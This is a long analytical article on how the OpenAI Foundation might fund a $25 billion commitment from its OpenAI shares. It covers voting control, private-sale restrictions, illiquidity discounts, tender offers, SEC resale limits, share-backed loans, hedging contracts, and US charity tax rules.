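Ordinary votes are more useful when the Foundation wants a proposal to pass. If it wanted to extend the mission-only rule to lobbying, for example, its directors could propose the change, but shareholders would still have to approve it. With 22% of the votes, the Foundation would need about 36% of the other holders' votes. It would need 37.5% after a $25 billion sale, and just over half if it had no ordinary shares. These figures assume that the Class N stock doesn't also carry a majority in votes on the certificate. If it does, the ordinary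 shares would matter even less.

Ordinary votes could also decide a proposal that does not need the Foundation's consent. One possible example is an increase in the number of authorised non-voting shares. The Foundation's directors could refuse to put such a change to shareholders, but if they did propose it, the Foundation's 22% might help decide the result.

### Comparison with a one-share-one-vote company

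In a company where every share carries one vote on directors, the same sale could end a charity's voting majority. A charity with 51% of a $1.25 trillion company would fall to 49% by selling $25 billion of shares, and the other shareholders could then elect the board if they all voted together. The charity might keep control for years because not everyone votes, but it could no longer count on it.

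When the OpenAI Foundation sells the same two percentage points of ordinary shares, investors need 83% of their votes to remove a director, down from 85%, and the Foundation still chooses the replacement.

Unless the certificate has an undisclosed minimum-holding clause, the Foundation could therefore sell $25 billion of stock to fund its spending and keep most of its control. Selling weakens its protection of individual directors, and the effect would become serious if it sold most of its stake. But keeping all its shares would not preserve its current percentage. OpenAI plans to go public in 2027, and if it issued new voting shares equal to 5% of the enlarged company, the Foundation would lose another 1.1 points without raising any money for its grants.

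## Selling shares in a company that is not listed

The Foundation's ordinary shares were worth about $275 billion at the price investors paid in November 2026. But until the company lists on a stock exchange, the Foundation can sell shares only by finding a private buyer, agreeing a price and probably getting the company's consent. The Foundation has promised to spend $25 billion, which is more than the roughly $16 billion that OpenAI's staff raised over five years by selling shares through offers the company organised.

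### Restrictions on sellers and buyers

A shareholder in a listed company can sell to a stranger without asking anyone, but private companies usually prevent this through their bylaws or agreements with shareholders. A shareholder who finds a buyer typically has to tell the company who the buyer is and what they will pay. The company then has a few weeks to buy the shares itself on the same terms (a right of first refusal), and existing investors may get the same chance after it. Even if nobody matches the offer, the board may be able to refuse the transfer. Some buyers stay away because they could spend months studying a company only for someone else to buy the shares.

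OpenAI has such restrictions. In August 2025 it warned the public that it would not recognise sales that evaded them, and that whatever the buyer got would have no economic value.

The terms that apply to the Foundation's ordinary shares are not public, though its agreement with California does not limit their sale. If the Foundation needs the company's consent to sell, it would have to ask directors it appointed, most of whom also sit on its own board. They would be unlikely to refuse outright, but they also have duties to the company and might ask the Foundation to wait if its sale would compete with the company's fundraising.

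Because OpenAI has not registered its shares for sale to the public, US securities law would require the Foundation to sell privately, in practice to institutions and very wealthy people. Few of them can put several billion dollars into one private company. The buyers in the October 2025 secondary share sale included SoftBank, Thrive Capital, Dragoneer, the Abu Dhabi fund MGX and T. Rowe Price, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI hits $500 billion valuation after secondary share sale*. At least three of the five had already invested in OpenAI.

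These buyers may later sell. Thrive first backed OpenAI in 2022, at a valuation of $29 billion, and by August 2026 it was selling part of its stake, as Stanciuc reported in *Thrive Capital's first investor letter* (2026). The sale is encouraging for the Foundation because it suggests that large holders can sell outside the offers OpenAI arranges for staff, but Thrive and the Foundation would be looking for the same buyers.

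### Prices from small trades

The $275 billion figure is the latest share price multiplied by the number of shares the Foundation owns. That price came from a sale of about 1.2% of the company ($15 billion at $1.25 trillion). The staff sale of October 2025 covered 1.3% of the company, and the buyback of August 2026 covered 0.8%.

Small sales go to the investors who value the company most. To sell 22% of the company, the Foundation would also need buyers who value it less, so it would probably have to lower the price. OpenAI's November fundraising fits this pattern. By 12 November, the company had raised only half the maximum it sought, at a valuation one-sixth lower than it had wanted.

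A headline valuation is also calculated as if all shares were equally valuable. New investors in private companies often receive preferred shares, whose holders get their money back first if the company is sold or closed, while founders and staff usually hold common shares without that protection. In 2020 the finance professors Will Gornall and Ilya Strebulaev estimated that the headline valuations of 135 American start-ups, each valued above $1 billion, averaged 48% above fair value. The gap at OpenAI may be much smaller. In August 2026 the company paid its staff the same price per share that investors had paid in March, although staff shares probably carry fewer protections.

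### The discount for illiquidity

An asset is illiquid if its owner can't sell it quickly at close to its full value. Buyers pay less for illiquid shares because they may be unable to sell them when they need cash or when the company's prospects worsen.

Researchers have mostly measured this discount in companies that are already listed. These companies sometimes sell new shares privately to buyers who are barred from reselling them on the exchange for a fixed period. The difference between the private price and the market price on the same day estimates the cost of the restriction. A 1971 study by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) found an average discount of about 26%. A 1991 study by William Silber, an economist at New York University, found about 34% in 69 sales from the 1980s.

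These averages probably overstate the effect of illiquidity. Private buyers also want payment for investigating the company, and companies that sell shares this way are often small or in trouble. Mukesh Bajaj and colleagues (2001) tried to separate these effects by comparing private sales of restricted shares with private sales of shares that buyers could resell freely. The average discount was 28% for restricted shares and 14% for the others. After adjusting for other differences between the companies, they attributed only about 7 percentage points of the discount to the restriction on resale.

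Another method treats the discount as the price of insurance, as the valuation specialist David Chaffe proposed in 1993. Someone who must hold a share for a year could buy a put option, a contract that lets them sell at today's price when the year ends. If interest and dividends are zero, the standard Black–Scholes formula gives its cost as a fraction of the share price:

2*N*(*σ*√*T* / 2) − 1

Here *σ* is the share's annual volatility, *T* is the wait in years, and *N* is the cumulative normal distribution. With a volatility of 50%, the cost is about 14% for a six-month wait, 20% for one year and 28% for two. The method may overstate the discount, because a put option guarantees today's price, while a shareholder who is free to sell gets only the market price.

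To raise $25 billion at 7% below the November price, the Foundation would have to sell shares worth $26.9 billion on paper, or about 2.2% of the company. At 34% below, it would have to sell $37.9 billion of shares, or 3.0%. The $11 billion difference is many times what the Foundation has given away so far.

Sales of OpenAI shares by its staff show no obvious discount. Staff sold in October 2025 at a valuation of $500 billion, although the company's funding round that year had valued it at $300 billion. But buyers in those sales wanted more shares than the staff were willing to sell, and demand may not exceed supply in a sale several times as large.

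### How a tender offer works

Private companies usually let staff sell through a tender offer, which is an organised offer to buy shares from existing holders at a set price within a set period. It normally takes five steps:

1. The company and one or more lead buyers agree a price per share and a maximum total.
2. The company decides who may sell and how much each person may sell.
3. It sends the eligible holders an offer document, and they choose how many shares to put forward before a deadline.
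4. If they put forward more than the maximum, the offer is oversubscribed, and the company usually cuts everyone back by the same proportion.
5. The buyers pay, and the company records them as the new owners.

Federal tender offer rules apply to private companies too. They have long required an offer to stay open for at least 20 business days, and for at least ten business days after any change in price. Buyers must pay promptly, and nobody may mislead the holders. But the rule that an offer must be open to every holder of a class of shares applies only after the company has registered that class with the SEC, which companies normally do when they list. Until then, OpenAI can limit an offer to its staff and exclude the Foundation.

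Suppose buyers in a tender offer will take $10 billion of OpenAI shares, and staff want to sell that much. If the Foundation offers another $25 billion, each holder can sell only 29% of what they offered. The Foundation would raise about $7.1 billion, and staff would raise $2.9 billion instead of $10 billion. The company would be unlikely to accept that result, because tender offers exist largely to keep staff from leaving. The Foundation would do better to negotiate a separate sale.

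### The October 2025 sale

In August 2025 OpenAI planned a share sale of about $6 billion, and by September it had raised the limit to $10.3 billion. Holders had until the end of September to opt in, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI Upsizes Employee Share Sale to $10.3 Billion at $500 Billion Valuation*. They sold $6.6 billion, about two-thirds of the limit. OpenAI staff saw the shortfall as a sign of confidence in the company, SiliconANGLE reported in *OpenAI reportedly closes new $6.6B secondary sale at $500B valuation* (2025).

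Only current and former staff who had held their shares for at least two years could sell. More than 600 sold shares, and about 75 of them reached the limit of $30 million per person, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's internal share sale minted roughly 75 multimillionaires*. Together, those 75 sold about $2.25 billion, roughly a third of the total. OpenAI had tripled the limit from $10 million at investors' request, which added at least $1.5 billion to the sale. The Foundation would have to sell more than 800 times the $30 million limit to raise $25 billion.

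Reports differ on the valuation. Bloomberg's report of the completed sale (Ghaffary's *OpenAI valuation reaches $500 billion, topping Musk's SpaceX*, 2025) gives $500 billion, as do an Associated Press story in Newsday and the Reuters figures that The Decoder cites. Particle.news' *OpenAI Employees Sell $6.6 Billion in Shares in Pre-IPO Tender* gives $400 billion, and Miller's *OpenAI Employees Gain Substantial Wealth Through Recent Tender Offer* (2026) gives about $150 billion.

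The correct figure is almost certainly $500 billion, which matches the valuation implied by the Foundation's stake at the recapitalization later that month. Miller seems to have used a figure from the year before. Goldman (2024) reported a valuation of $157 billion in December 2024, when SoftBank was buying shares from about 400 current and former employees at $210 each. There is no similar explanation for the $400 billion figure, but it conflicts with every report from the time of the sale.

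### The August 2026 buyback

In August 2026 OpenAI bought about $7 billion of shares from current and former staff, at a price that valued the company at $852 billion. It used its own cash and brought in no outside buyers, according to 赵 in *OpenAI斥资70亿美元回购员工股份，估值8520亿美元静待上市窗口*.

In June, *AI liquidity* (Wilson, 2026) described plans for a sale at a valuation of $730 billion. The two valuations imply the same share price, but only one includes the money investors added in March.

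Wilson counts at least eight OpenAI share sales in the five years to June 2026, which paid staff more than $9 billion. The August buyback brings the total to about $16 billion. The two largest sales together raised $13.6 billion, just over half of the $25 billion promise.

Investors would have bought more shares than these totals. Anthropic's staff also sold less in early 2026 than investors wanted to buy, according to 金融界's *传OpenAI回购70亿美元员工持股为潜在IPO做准备 估值维持8520亿美元* (2026), possibly because some expected a better price after a listing. The March funding round shows that investors could find far more than $25 billion for OpenAI. If $25 billion of that round had been spent on the Foundation's shares, the Foundation could have paid for its whole promise, but the company would have received $97 billion instead of $122 billion.

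### Whether the Foundation has sold

The Foundation almost certainly sold no shares in either deal. The first ended by 2 October 2025, nearly four weeks before the recapitalization gave the Foundation its shares. *OpenAI staffers to sell $6 billion in stock to SoftBank, other investors* (Clark, 2025) reports that OpenAI's investors couldn't take part either. In the published accounts of the 2026 buyback, all the sellers were current or former staff.

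It is harder to tell whether the Foundation has sold shares privately. OpenAI announced the $25 billion commitment "with no mention of planned sales", as Davidmanheim pointed out in *$1 billion is not enough* (2026), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. After the tax filing became public, a Foundation spokesperson said its shares would support its mission, according to 钛媒体's *OpenAI非营利基金会资产达1670亿美元，成为美国资产规模最大的慈善机构*. That could mean selling the shares or keeping them.

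The OpenAI Foundation's reported holdings are consistent with at most a small sale of shares. Its equity was worth more at the end of 2025 than in October. A $500 million sale at the March 2026 price would have been 0.06% of the company, too little to show up in the rounded percentages that OpenAI publishes. The Foundation could therefore have sold shares to pay for its 2026 grants without anyone outside noticing.

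### Selling to investors or back to the company

When the Foundation sells shares to an investor, the investor pays and gets the votes. The company's cash and its number of shares stay the same. In a buyback, the company pays, and nobody can vote the shares it has bought. Every remaining holder then owns a larger fraction of a company with less cash.

Suppose the Foundation owns 22% of a company worth $1.25 trillion and sells $25 billion of shares, or 2% of the company. If investors buy the shares, the Foundation keeps 20%. If the company buys them back, the Foundation owns 20 of every 98 remaining shares, or 20.4%. Its stake is worth $250 billion in both cases, because the buyback reduces the company's value by $25 billion.

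The same effect helped the Foundation slightly in August. Buying out $7 billion of staff shares at a company valuation of $852 billion would have raised a 22.3% stake to about 22.5%, offsetting roughly two-thirds of the dilution from the November funding.

A buyback uses money the company wants to spend on computing power. A $25 billion buyback would have taken about a fifth of what OpenAI raised in March, while its losses were widening. It would also create a conflict of interest, because nearly the same directors would negotiate the price for both sides. A price set too high would hurt the company and its other shareholders, and one set too low would hurt the Foundation. In a sale to outside investors, the Foundation would get a price from buyers with no seat on either board.

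### OpenAI's plans for a listing

A stock market listing would give the Foundation many more possible buyers. In June 2026, the week OpenAI announced its confidential filing, Altman told staff that he expected the company to list "within the next year" (The News International, *OpenAI files for IPO, eyes debut within next year; report*, 2026). In August, finance chief Sarah Friar told staff that the listing would happen in 2027, or sooner if growth held up (Dina, *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says*, 2026). On 4 November, company president Greg Brockman said he expected OpenAI to be ready to list in 2027, but did not promise that it would do so that year (Kitson, *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*, 2026).

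The Foundation could sell some of its shares in the company's initial public offering (IPO), when investment banks sell shares to the public for the first time. Most shares sold in an IPO are usually new ones, which raise money for the company, but existing shareholders can also sell some of theirs and keep the proceeds. The company would have to state in the prospectus how many shares the Foundation was selling. The banks might resist a large sale, because investors could wonder why the charity that controls the company wanted to reduce its stake, and because the Foundation's shares would compete with the company's new shares for buyers.

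Holders who don't sell in the offering usually have to wait. The banks ask them to sign a lock-up, an agreement not to sell for a period after the listing, typically 180 days. A lock-up is a contract, so the Foundation could ask for an exception that let it raise money for grants. Without an exception, it would need enough cash before the listing to pay for at least six months of giving.

### Limits on holders who control a company

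After the lock-up, the Foundation would still face limits that most shareholders do not. The SEC's Rule 144 sets conditions for reselling unregistered shares on the open market, and they are stricter for an "affiliate", meaning someone who controls the company or is under common control with it. The Foundation appoints the whole board, so it would be an affiliate even if it owned very few ordinary shares.

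In any three months, an affiliate may sell no more than 1% of the outstanding shares of that class or the average weekly trading volume over the previous four weeks, whichever is larger. The affiliate must also file a public notice of larger sales, and the company must be up to date with its financial reports.

If the company has one main class of ordinary shares and is worth $852 billion, the 1% limit is about $8.5 billion a quarter, or $34 billion a year. The limit resets after three months, so the Foundation could raise $25 billion in three sales over slightly more than six months.

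| Value of the company | 1% limit per quarter | Sales needed to raise $25 billion | Shortest time from first sale to last |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | $5 billion | 5 | 12 months |
| $852 billion | $8.5 billion | 3 | 6 months |
| $1.25 trillion | $12.5 billion | 2 | 3 months |

If OpenAI listed in June 2027 at $852 billion with a 180-day lock-up, the Foundation could start selling shares in December and have sold $25 billion worth by June 2028. It could sell faster if average weekly trading volume exceeded 1% of the company's shares. It could also ask OpenAI to register a block of the Foundation's shares with the SEC, since Rule 144's volume limit would not apply to registered shares.

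Davidmanheim argues that the Foundation should give away tens of billions of dollars a year. Share sales on the scale of past staff sales could not have raised that much. After a listing, Rule 144 would allow the Foundation to sell enough shares, but selling that many might lower the price.

SpaceX raised $75 billion in 2026 in the largest IPO in history. Wilson puts its value at the time at $1.77 trillion, so SpaceX sold about 4% of the company. If OpenAI sold the same fraction, a sale by the Foundation of 1% of OpenAI would equal nearly a quarter of the shares sold in the offering. More shares would become available when the lock-up ended, but the Foundation would then be selling at the same time as staff and early investors.

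### The effect of large sales on the price

A large sale of shares can lower their price because the seller needs more buyers, or because investors suspect that the seller knows something bad about the company. In 1972, the economist Myron Scholes tried to tell these explanations apart using several hundred large sales of listed shares. Prices fell by about 2% on average, and larger sales did not lead to clearly larger falls. The seller's identity mattered more, with the largest falls after sales by companies and their officers and the smallest after sales by banks, insurers and estates, which often sell for reasons unrelated to the company's prospects.

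Share prices also tend to fall when a lock-up ends, even though investors know the date in advance. Laura Field and Gordon Hanka (2001) studied 1,948 lock-ups and found an average fall of 1.5% over three days.

The Foundation would be hard to classify as a seller because it needs cash for grants but also has more inside knowledge than almost any other shareholder. Its Safety and Security Committee may learn weeks before the public that a major model is too dangerous to release. If the Foundation sold shares during those weeks, it could break insider trading law. If it often stopped selling without explanation, investors might guess that the committee had found a problem.

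The usual solution is a trading plan under another SEC rule, 10b5-1. The holder sets the dates and amounts in advance, while it has no important inside information, and a broker then carries out the sales. If the Foundation also published its plan and its grant budget, investors would have less reason to read each sale as a warning. Davidmanheim similarly argues that sales would suggest a lack of confidence mainly if the Foundation didn't spend the money.

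He also argues, less convincingly, that if the Foundation's sales could make the price collapse, the company must be in a bubble. But a price based on 1% of the shares may fall when a much larger block comes up for sale, even if the business is sound. Buyers disagree about what OpenAI is worth, and many are wary of putting too much money into one company.

Davidmanheim accepts that selling would probably reduce the value of shares held by staff and investors, but says the Foundation is not responsible for protecting them. The Foundation's duty is to its mission, but it would also lose money on the shares it kept. If it sold $25 billion of shares at the November price, it would still hold about $250 billion. A lasting 2% fall in the price would then cost it $5 billion, a fifth of what it had raised, and a lasting 10% fall would cost it $25 billion, as much as the whole sale raised.

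Small, regular sales would reduce this risk, but they would expose the Foundation to later changes in the price. At a valuation of $1.25 trillion, it would have to sell 0.16% of the company each quarter to raise $2 billion. If the price halved, it would have to sell twice as many shares or cut its grants.

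## Raising money without selling shares

The Foundation could probably borrow several billion dollars against its OpenAI shares now while keeping the voting rights. SoftBank, the Japanese investment group, borrowed $10 billion this way in August 2026. But the Foundation has no known income large enough to repay such a loan, so it would probably have to sell shares later. The other options either raise much less money today or depend on a stock market listing.

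### Dividends

A dividend is a payment a company makes to its shareholders in proportion to their shares. It suits a charity that wants to keep control, because the charity receives cash without giving up votes. Foundations that own mature companies, such as the one that controls the Danish drug maker Novo Nordisk, fund much of their giving with dividends, because those companies earn more than they can usefully reinvest.

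OpenAI is losing money and needs the money it raises for computing power. Delaware law might still let it pay a dividend, because a company may pay out whatever assets it has beyond its debts and stated capital. But the cash would come from recent investors, and most of it would go back to them. With 22% of the shares, the Foundation would receive $1 billion only if the company paid out about $4.5 billion. To give the Foundation $25 billion, the company would have to pay out $114 billion, nearly everything it raised in March.

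Dividends could bring the Foundation a lot of money if OpenAI becomes very profitable. A yearly dividend totaling 1% of OpenAI's November value of $1.25 trillion would give the Foundation about $2.75 billion.

### Loans secured on shares

A shareholder can pledge shares to a lender as security for a loan. If the share price falls, the loan-to-value ratio (the loan divided by the value of the pledged shares) rises. If the ratio exceeds a level set in the contract, the lender can make a margin call, which is a demand for more security or early repayment. If the borrower can't meet the call, the lender can sell the shares. Until then, the borrower normally keeps the votes.

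SoftBank's attempts to borrow against its OpenAI shares suggest what lenders would ask of the Foundation. In April 2026, SoftBank sought a two-year, $10 billion loan, with an option to extend it for a third year, at 4.25 percentage points above SOFR, a benchmark rate for overnight dollar loans. That came to about 7.88% a year, according to Creative Collaboration's *SoftBank seeks $10B margin loan backed by OpenAI shares at SOFR+425bps* (2026). Lenders could not agree on what shares in an unlisted company were worth, and in May SoftBank cut its target to $6 billion. In July it raised its target back to $10 billion and added a guarantee, which lets lenders pursue SoftBank itself if the shares don't cover the debt, according to The Next Web's *SoftBank seeks a second $10bn loan against its OpenAI stake*.

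Goldman Sachs, JPMorgan, Mizuho, Apollo and Sumitomo Mitsui arranged the final two-year loan. SoftBank may have to add cash or repay early if OpenAI's preferred shares fall sharply in value, according to 金融界's *软银(SFTBY.US)AI豪赌再加码！抵押OpenAI股份获百亿美元贷款* (2026). In late August, Bloomberg reported that SoftBank wanted another $10 billion for its OpenAI stake. 凤凰网's *软银第二季度净亏损约70亿美元，数据中心预付款与融资成本双重承压* (2026) reports that SoftBank borrowed $11.87 billion through a term loan that quarter, but it is unclear whether OpenAI shares secured the loan.

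Listed shares make better security for a loan than unlisted ones. When SoftBank borrowed $8 billion against its holding in the Chinese retailer Alibaba in 2018, it paid only 1.5 percentage points above the benchmark rate. Those lenders could have sold the shares on the open market the morning after a default, according to The Next Web. SoftBank also borrowed $20 billion against a $115 billion stake in the listed chip designer Arm without having to guarantee the debt, according to Tiger Brokers' *SoftBank Loads Up On Debt to Pay for OpenAI Bet*.

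A guarantee would be harder for the Foundation to provide than it was for SoftBank. SoftBank owns other valuable assets, including Arm and a holding in the chipmaker Intel that was worth $12.1 billion in June. Almost everything the Foundation could offer is in OpenAI, so its guarantee would lose value whenever the pledged shares did. A guarantee could also put control at risk. After a default, lenders can ask a court for a borrower's other property, which for the Foundation includes its Class N stock. Any loan contract should therefore bar the lenders from taking that stock.

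The Foundation has more shares to pledge than SoftBank. SoftBank's $10 billion loan was about 9% of the paper value of its whole OpenAI stake, by The Next Web's calculation. At the same ratio, the Foundation could borrow about $25 billion against its $275 billion stake, enough to cover its entire promise. SoftBank may have pledged only part of its stake, in which case its lenders accepted a higher ratio of loan to collateral. But SoftBank pledged preferred shares, and lenders might lend less against the Foundation's shares if those are common stock.

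Borrowing $25 billion would also be difficult because the banks already have a lot at risk in OpenAI. Many of the lenders in August had also lent SoftBank money to buy its OpenAI stake (Hoffman, 2026, *Masa Son doubles down on AI bets*). A first loan of $5 billion to $10 billion seems more realistic. A $25 billion loan at 7.88% would also cost nearly $2 billion a year in interest, about twice what the Foundation planned to spend in its first year of large grants.

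### A $5 billion loan when the price halves

Suppose the Foundation pledges $20 billion of shares, or 1.6% of the company at the November price, and borrows $5 billion, for a loan-to-value ratio of 25%. Under the contract, the lender can make a margin call when the ratio reaches 40%, and the Foundation must then bring it back to 25%.

If the share price halves, the pledged shares are worth $10 billion and the loan-to-value ratio rises to 50%. The Foundation could meet the margin call by pledging another $10 billion of shares or repaying $2.5 billion in cash. If it has already spent the loan on grants and the lender won't accept its other shares as security, the lender can sell some of the pledged shares to reduce the debt.

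The lender has to sell more than $2.5 billion of shares, because each sale reduces the security as well as the debt. If the debt is *L*, the shares are worth *V* and the target ratio is *r*, the necessary sale is

(*L* − *rV*) / (1 − *r*).

Here that is (5 − 2.5) / 0.75, or about $3.3 billion. It leaves a debt of $1.67 billion and shares worth $6.67 billion, which restores the 25% ratio.

If the lender instead demanded full repayment, the Foundation would have to sell $5 billion of shares at half the original price. Those shares would carry 0.8% of the company's votes. The Foundation could have raised the same amount by selling 0.4% of the company at the start. If a forced private sale required a further 34% discount, the Foundation would lose 1.2%, and its holding would fall from 22.0% to 20.8%. That would be an expensive way to fund grants, but it would barely change the Foundation's power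 to protect a director. The same failure on a $25 billion loan would reduce its holding to about 16%.

A loan could cause a more serious problem in the Safety and Security Committee. If the committee halted an important model, the share price might fall far enough to trigger a margin call. The Foundation's directors would then have a financial reason to let the release go ahead, in a decision where their duty is to consider only the mission. A small loan against a large number of shares would reduce this pressure, and a contract without margin calls would remove most of it.

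Borrowing costs less than selling if private buyers demand a large enough discount. Two years of interest on $5 billion at 7.88% comes to about $790 million. Raising the same amount by selling shares would cost the Foundation about $380 million at a 7% discount and about $2.6 billion at a 34% discount. If the share price doesn't change, and the Foundation can sell without a discount after a listing, borrowing for two years is cheaper when today's discount is above about 14%. If the share price rises, borrowing becomes more favourable.

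### Exchangeable bonds, prepaid forwards and collars

These three contracts let a shareholder raise money, or protect the value of its shares, while postponing or avoiding a sale. In each case, suppose OpenAI has gone public, its shares trade at $100, and the Foundation wants to use 50 million of them, worth $5 billion.

An exchangeable bond is a loan that investors can choose to have repaid in another company's shares instead of cash. If shares were selling at $100, the Foundation could borrow $5 billion for five years and let investors exchange the bonds at $130 a share, or about 38.5 million shares. Investors would accept a low interest rate in return for that choice. If the price reached $160, they would take the shares, and the Foundation would have given up 38.5 million shares instead of the 50 million it would have sold at $100. If the price fell to $50, they would want their $5 billion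 back, and the Foundation might have to sell 100 million shares to pay them. The Foundation would keep the shares' votes until investors exchanged their bonds.

With a prepaid forward, a bank pays now for shares that it will receive later. It might pay the Foundation $4 billion today for up to 50 million shares, currently worth $5 billion, to be delivered in three years. If the share price were then $100 or less, the Foundation would hand over all 50 million. At $50, they would be worth only $2.5 billion, and the bank could not ask for more. Between $100 and $130, the Foundation would hand over shares worth $5 billion. Above $130, it would keep the first $30 of the gain on each share, so at $150 it would hand over 40 million. The $1 billion difference between the shares' current value and the payment covers the bank's interest and part of its risk. The Foundation would normally vote the shares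 until delivery. But banks often want to borrow the shares in the meantime and sell them to limit their own risk, and the votes would then pass to the buyers.

A collar sets a minimum and a maximum price for shares that the holder still owns. The Foundation could buy the right to sell its 50 million shares at $80, and pay for it by selling someone else the right to buy them at $130. If the price fell to $50, the Foundation could sell the shares for $4 billion instead of $2.5 billion. If it rose to $160, the Foundation would have to accept $6.5 billion for shares worth $8 billion. A collar raises no cash by itself, but a bank will usually lend more against shares that have a guaranteed minimum price. The Foundation would keep the votes unless either side used its right and the shares changed hands. In its *Q1 FY2026 Earnings Results* (2026), SoftBank Group lists collars alongside margin loans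 and share sales as ways to repay the $40 billion it arranged to borrow for its OpenAI investment.

A prepaid forward or a collar would leave the Foundation freer to halt a model than an ordinary loan would, because a fall in the share price would not normally lead to a demand for cash. As with a sale, the Foundation would have to agree the terms while it had no important inside information.

All three contracts are hard to arrange before OpenAI lists its shares. Banks and bond investors limit their risk by borrowing shares and selling them in the market, but OpenAI's shares don't have a market like that yet. Lock-up agreements also usually ban hedging, so these contracts might not be available until about six months after the listing.

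### Grants made in shares

The Foundation could give OpenAI shares to a university or another charity and let the recipient decide when to sell. A $100 million grant would be worth 0.008% of the company at the November price. The company would probably have to approve the transfer, as it would a private sale.

The recipient would then have the Foundation's problem on a smaller scale. A large university could hold the shares in its endowment until a listing and pay researchers from other funds in the meantime, but a community group with three employees couldn't pay them in shares. Either might find a private buyer, but would probably have to sell at a discount. If the share price halved before the recipient sold, a $100 million grant would be worth $50 million, unless the Foundation had promised to make up the difference.

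If the Foundation gave $25 billion of stock to charities, the votes would normally go with it, and the Foundation would keep 20% of the votes, as it would after a sale. But the charities might be more willing than investors to support a director who delayed a model for safety reasons. If they all did, they and the Foundation would still have 22% of the votes together. The Foundation could also ask the charities to sign an agreement to vote with it, but this would usually end when a charity sold its shares to an outside buyer, and it might make the charity look less independent.

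### Staff and technology from the company

The company must also support the Foundation under the Support and Services Agreement. The memorandum with the California Attorney General says that the company must provide, without payment, the staff, research, AI models and operational help that the Foundation reasonably needs for its mission. Access to research and intellectual property must preserve their value. If the two sides can't agree on what is reasonable, the Foundation board's decision "shall control".

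This right is unusually strong for a charity, and using it doesn't reduce the Foundation's voting power. The other shareholders bear most of the cost. If the company lent the Foundation 100 employees at $500,000 each, it would spend $50 million a year. The Foundation would bear about $11 million of that through its 22% stake, and the other shareholders would bear the rest. If the Foundation sold shares to pay for the staff itself, it would bear the whole cost.

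The agreement could cover most of the Foundation's own running costs and some of what its programmes need. Taylor wrote in March that the Foundation would bring AI researchers together with disease experts and give scientists AI tools. The company could supply the researchers and the tools, but less easily laboratory equipment, clinical trials or a community group's rent. "Resources" might be broad enough to include money, but the memorandum's examples are all people, technology and services. Free computing for grantees could be worth far more than free staff, though the company might argue that the Foundation itself doesn't need the computing.

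In practice, the company may be providing little. Not For Private Gain's *Update* (2026) rates it "potentially noncompliant" with this term, because the contract is not public and the Foundation appears to have no dedicated staff to oversee the company. That is weak evidence of a breach, since the company must provide only what the Foundation reasonably requires, and outsiders don't know what the Foundation has requested. The right to settle disputes also means less when nearly the same directors sit on both boards. Staff on loan from the company would be a poor choice to check its safety decisions, because they would be reviewing their own employer.

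The Foundation may be paying for things the company could fund. In June it became a founding partner of RAISE US, a nonprofit that helps American workers adapt to AI. Not For Private Gain points out that Amazon, Anthropic and Microsoft appeared to contribute company money. If OpenAI's business had done the same, the Foundation could have kept its cash for grants that no business would make.

### The routes ranked

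Before a listing, only a loan could bring the Foundation billions of dollars in cash. It would work best to pay for grants until the Foundation can sell shares on an exchange. If the company has not listed by the time a two-year loan comes due, the Foundation would have to renew the loan or sell shares privately, possibly under pressure. The amounts below are rough estimates.

| Route | What it could provide now | Main cost | Who votes the shares |
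|---|---|---|---|
| Loan secured on shares | $5–10 billion, or perhaps $25 billion at the very most | Interest near 8% a year and the risk of a forced sale | The Foundation, unless the lender sells them |
| Grants in shares | Perhaps $1–2 billion on paper, but little immediate cash | Recipients must wait to sell and may lose value | The recipients |
| Support and Services Agreement | Tens to hundreds of millions of dollars a year in staff and technology | Dependence on the company | The Foundation |
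| Exchangeable bonds, prepaid forwards and collars | Very little before a listing, then several billion dollars | Part of any future gain in the share price | The Foundation until delivery, unless it lends the shares |
| Dividends | Nothing | None to the Foundation's votes, but a heavy drain on the company | The Foundation |

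## What tax and charity law allow

US tax law stops most grant-making foundations from controlling a large company. This limit does not apply to the OpenAI Foundation because it counts as a public charity. In its 2024 tax return, the Foundation based that status on $7.7 million of gifts over five years. If it lost the status, it would probably have to give up its Class N stock, and selling ordinary shares would not prevent that.

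### The 20% limit on private foundations

Before 1969, a business owner could give shares to a foundation, take a tax deduction, and keep running the company through the foundation's votes. Congress limited this practice in the Tax Reform Act of 1969, according to IRS guidance.

Section 4943 of the U.S. Internal Revenue Code limits how much of a company a private foundation may own. Private foundations usually get their money from one person, family or company. A private foundation may hold up to 20% of a company's voting stock, minus whatever the foundation's insiders hold. These insiders, or "disqualified persons", include the foundation's directors, its large donors and their families.

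Suppose a founder leaves 60% of a $10 billion company to a foundation, and her family keeps 5%. The foundation may keep 15%. It must dispose of the other 45%, worth $4.5 billion, within five years, and it can't sell those shares to the family. The IRS can allow five more years for an unusually large and complex gift, if the foundation has tried to sell and could have done so only at well below market value.

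A foundation that misses the deadline owes 10% of the value of the excess shares each year, or $450 million in this example. If it still doesn't sell, it owes a further 200%, or $9 billion. The IRS's *Taxes on excess business holdings* explains that the foundation can avoid the second tax by disposing of the whole excess within a correction period.

The rule restricts voting power much more than wealth. If the insiders together hold no more than 20% of the voting stock, the foundation may also keep any amount of non-voting stock. In the example, it could convert all its shares into non-voting ones without losing any wealth.

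The limit rises to 35%, counting the insiders' shares, if outsiders have effective control of the company. Effective control can be hard to prove. The IRS guidance describes a case in which the outside shareholders lacked it because they had no agreement to vote together.

### The exception for Newman's Own

The actor Paul Newman left his food company, Newman's Own, to his foundation when he died in 2008. The foundation had ten years to sell, until November 2018. In February 2018, Congress created an exception for companies that a foundation owns outright.

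PolicyRisk's *Internal Revenue Code* reproduces the provision. A foundation must meet all of its conditions:

- it holds 100% of the voting stock and did not buy any of its stake;
- the company pays it an amount equal to its whole net operating income within 120 days of the end of each year;
- no large donor or donor's relative works for the company, helps run it or owes it money;
- most of the foundation's directors are not directors or officers of the company.

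The OpenAI Foundation fails the last condition because nearly all the same people sit on its board and the company's. Appointing different people would fix that, but the Foundation would still fail the payment condition once the company made a profit, because the investors who own more than three-quarters of the company would not let it give all its income to the Foundation.

### How the Foundation qualifies as a public charity

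Federal law treats every charity as a private foundation unless it fits one of several exceptions. Some exceptions depend on what the charity does, and cover churches, schools, hospitals, certain medical research organisations and organisations that test products for public safety. Others cover charities with broad public support, charities that earn much of their income from their charitable work, and "supporting organisations", which exist to help other public charities.

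In its 2024 return, the Foundation filled in only the schedule for publicly supported charities. To pass the main test, at least a third of a charity's support over five years must come from the public:

public support / total support ≥ 1/3.

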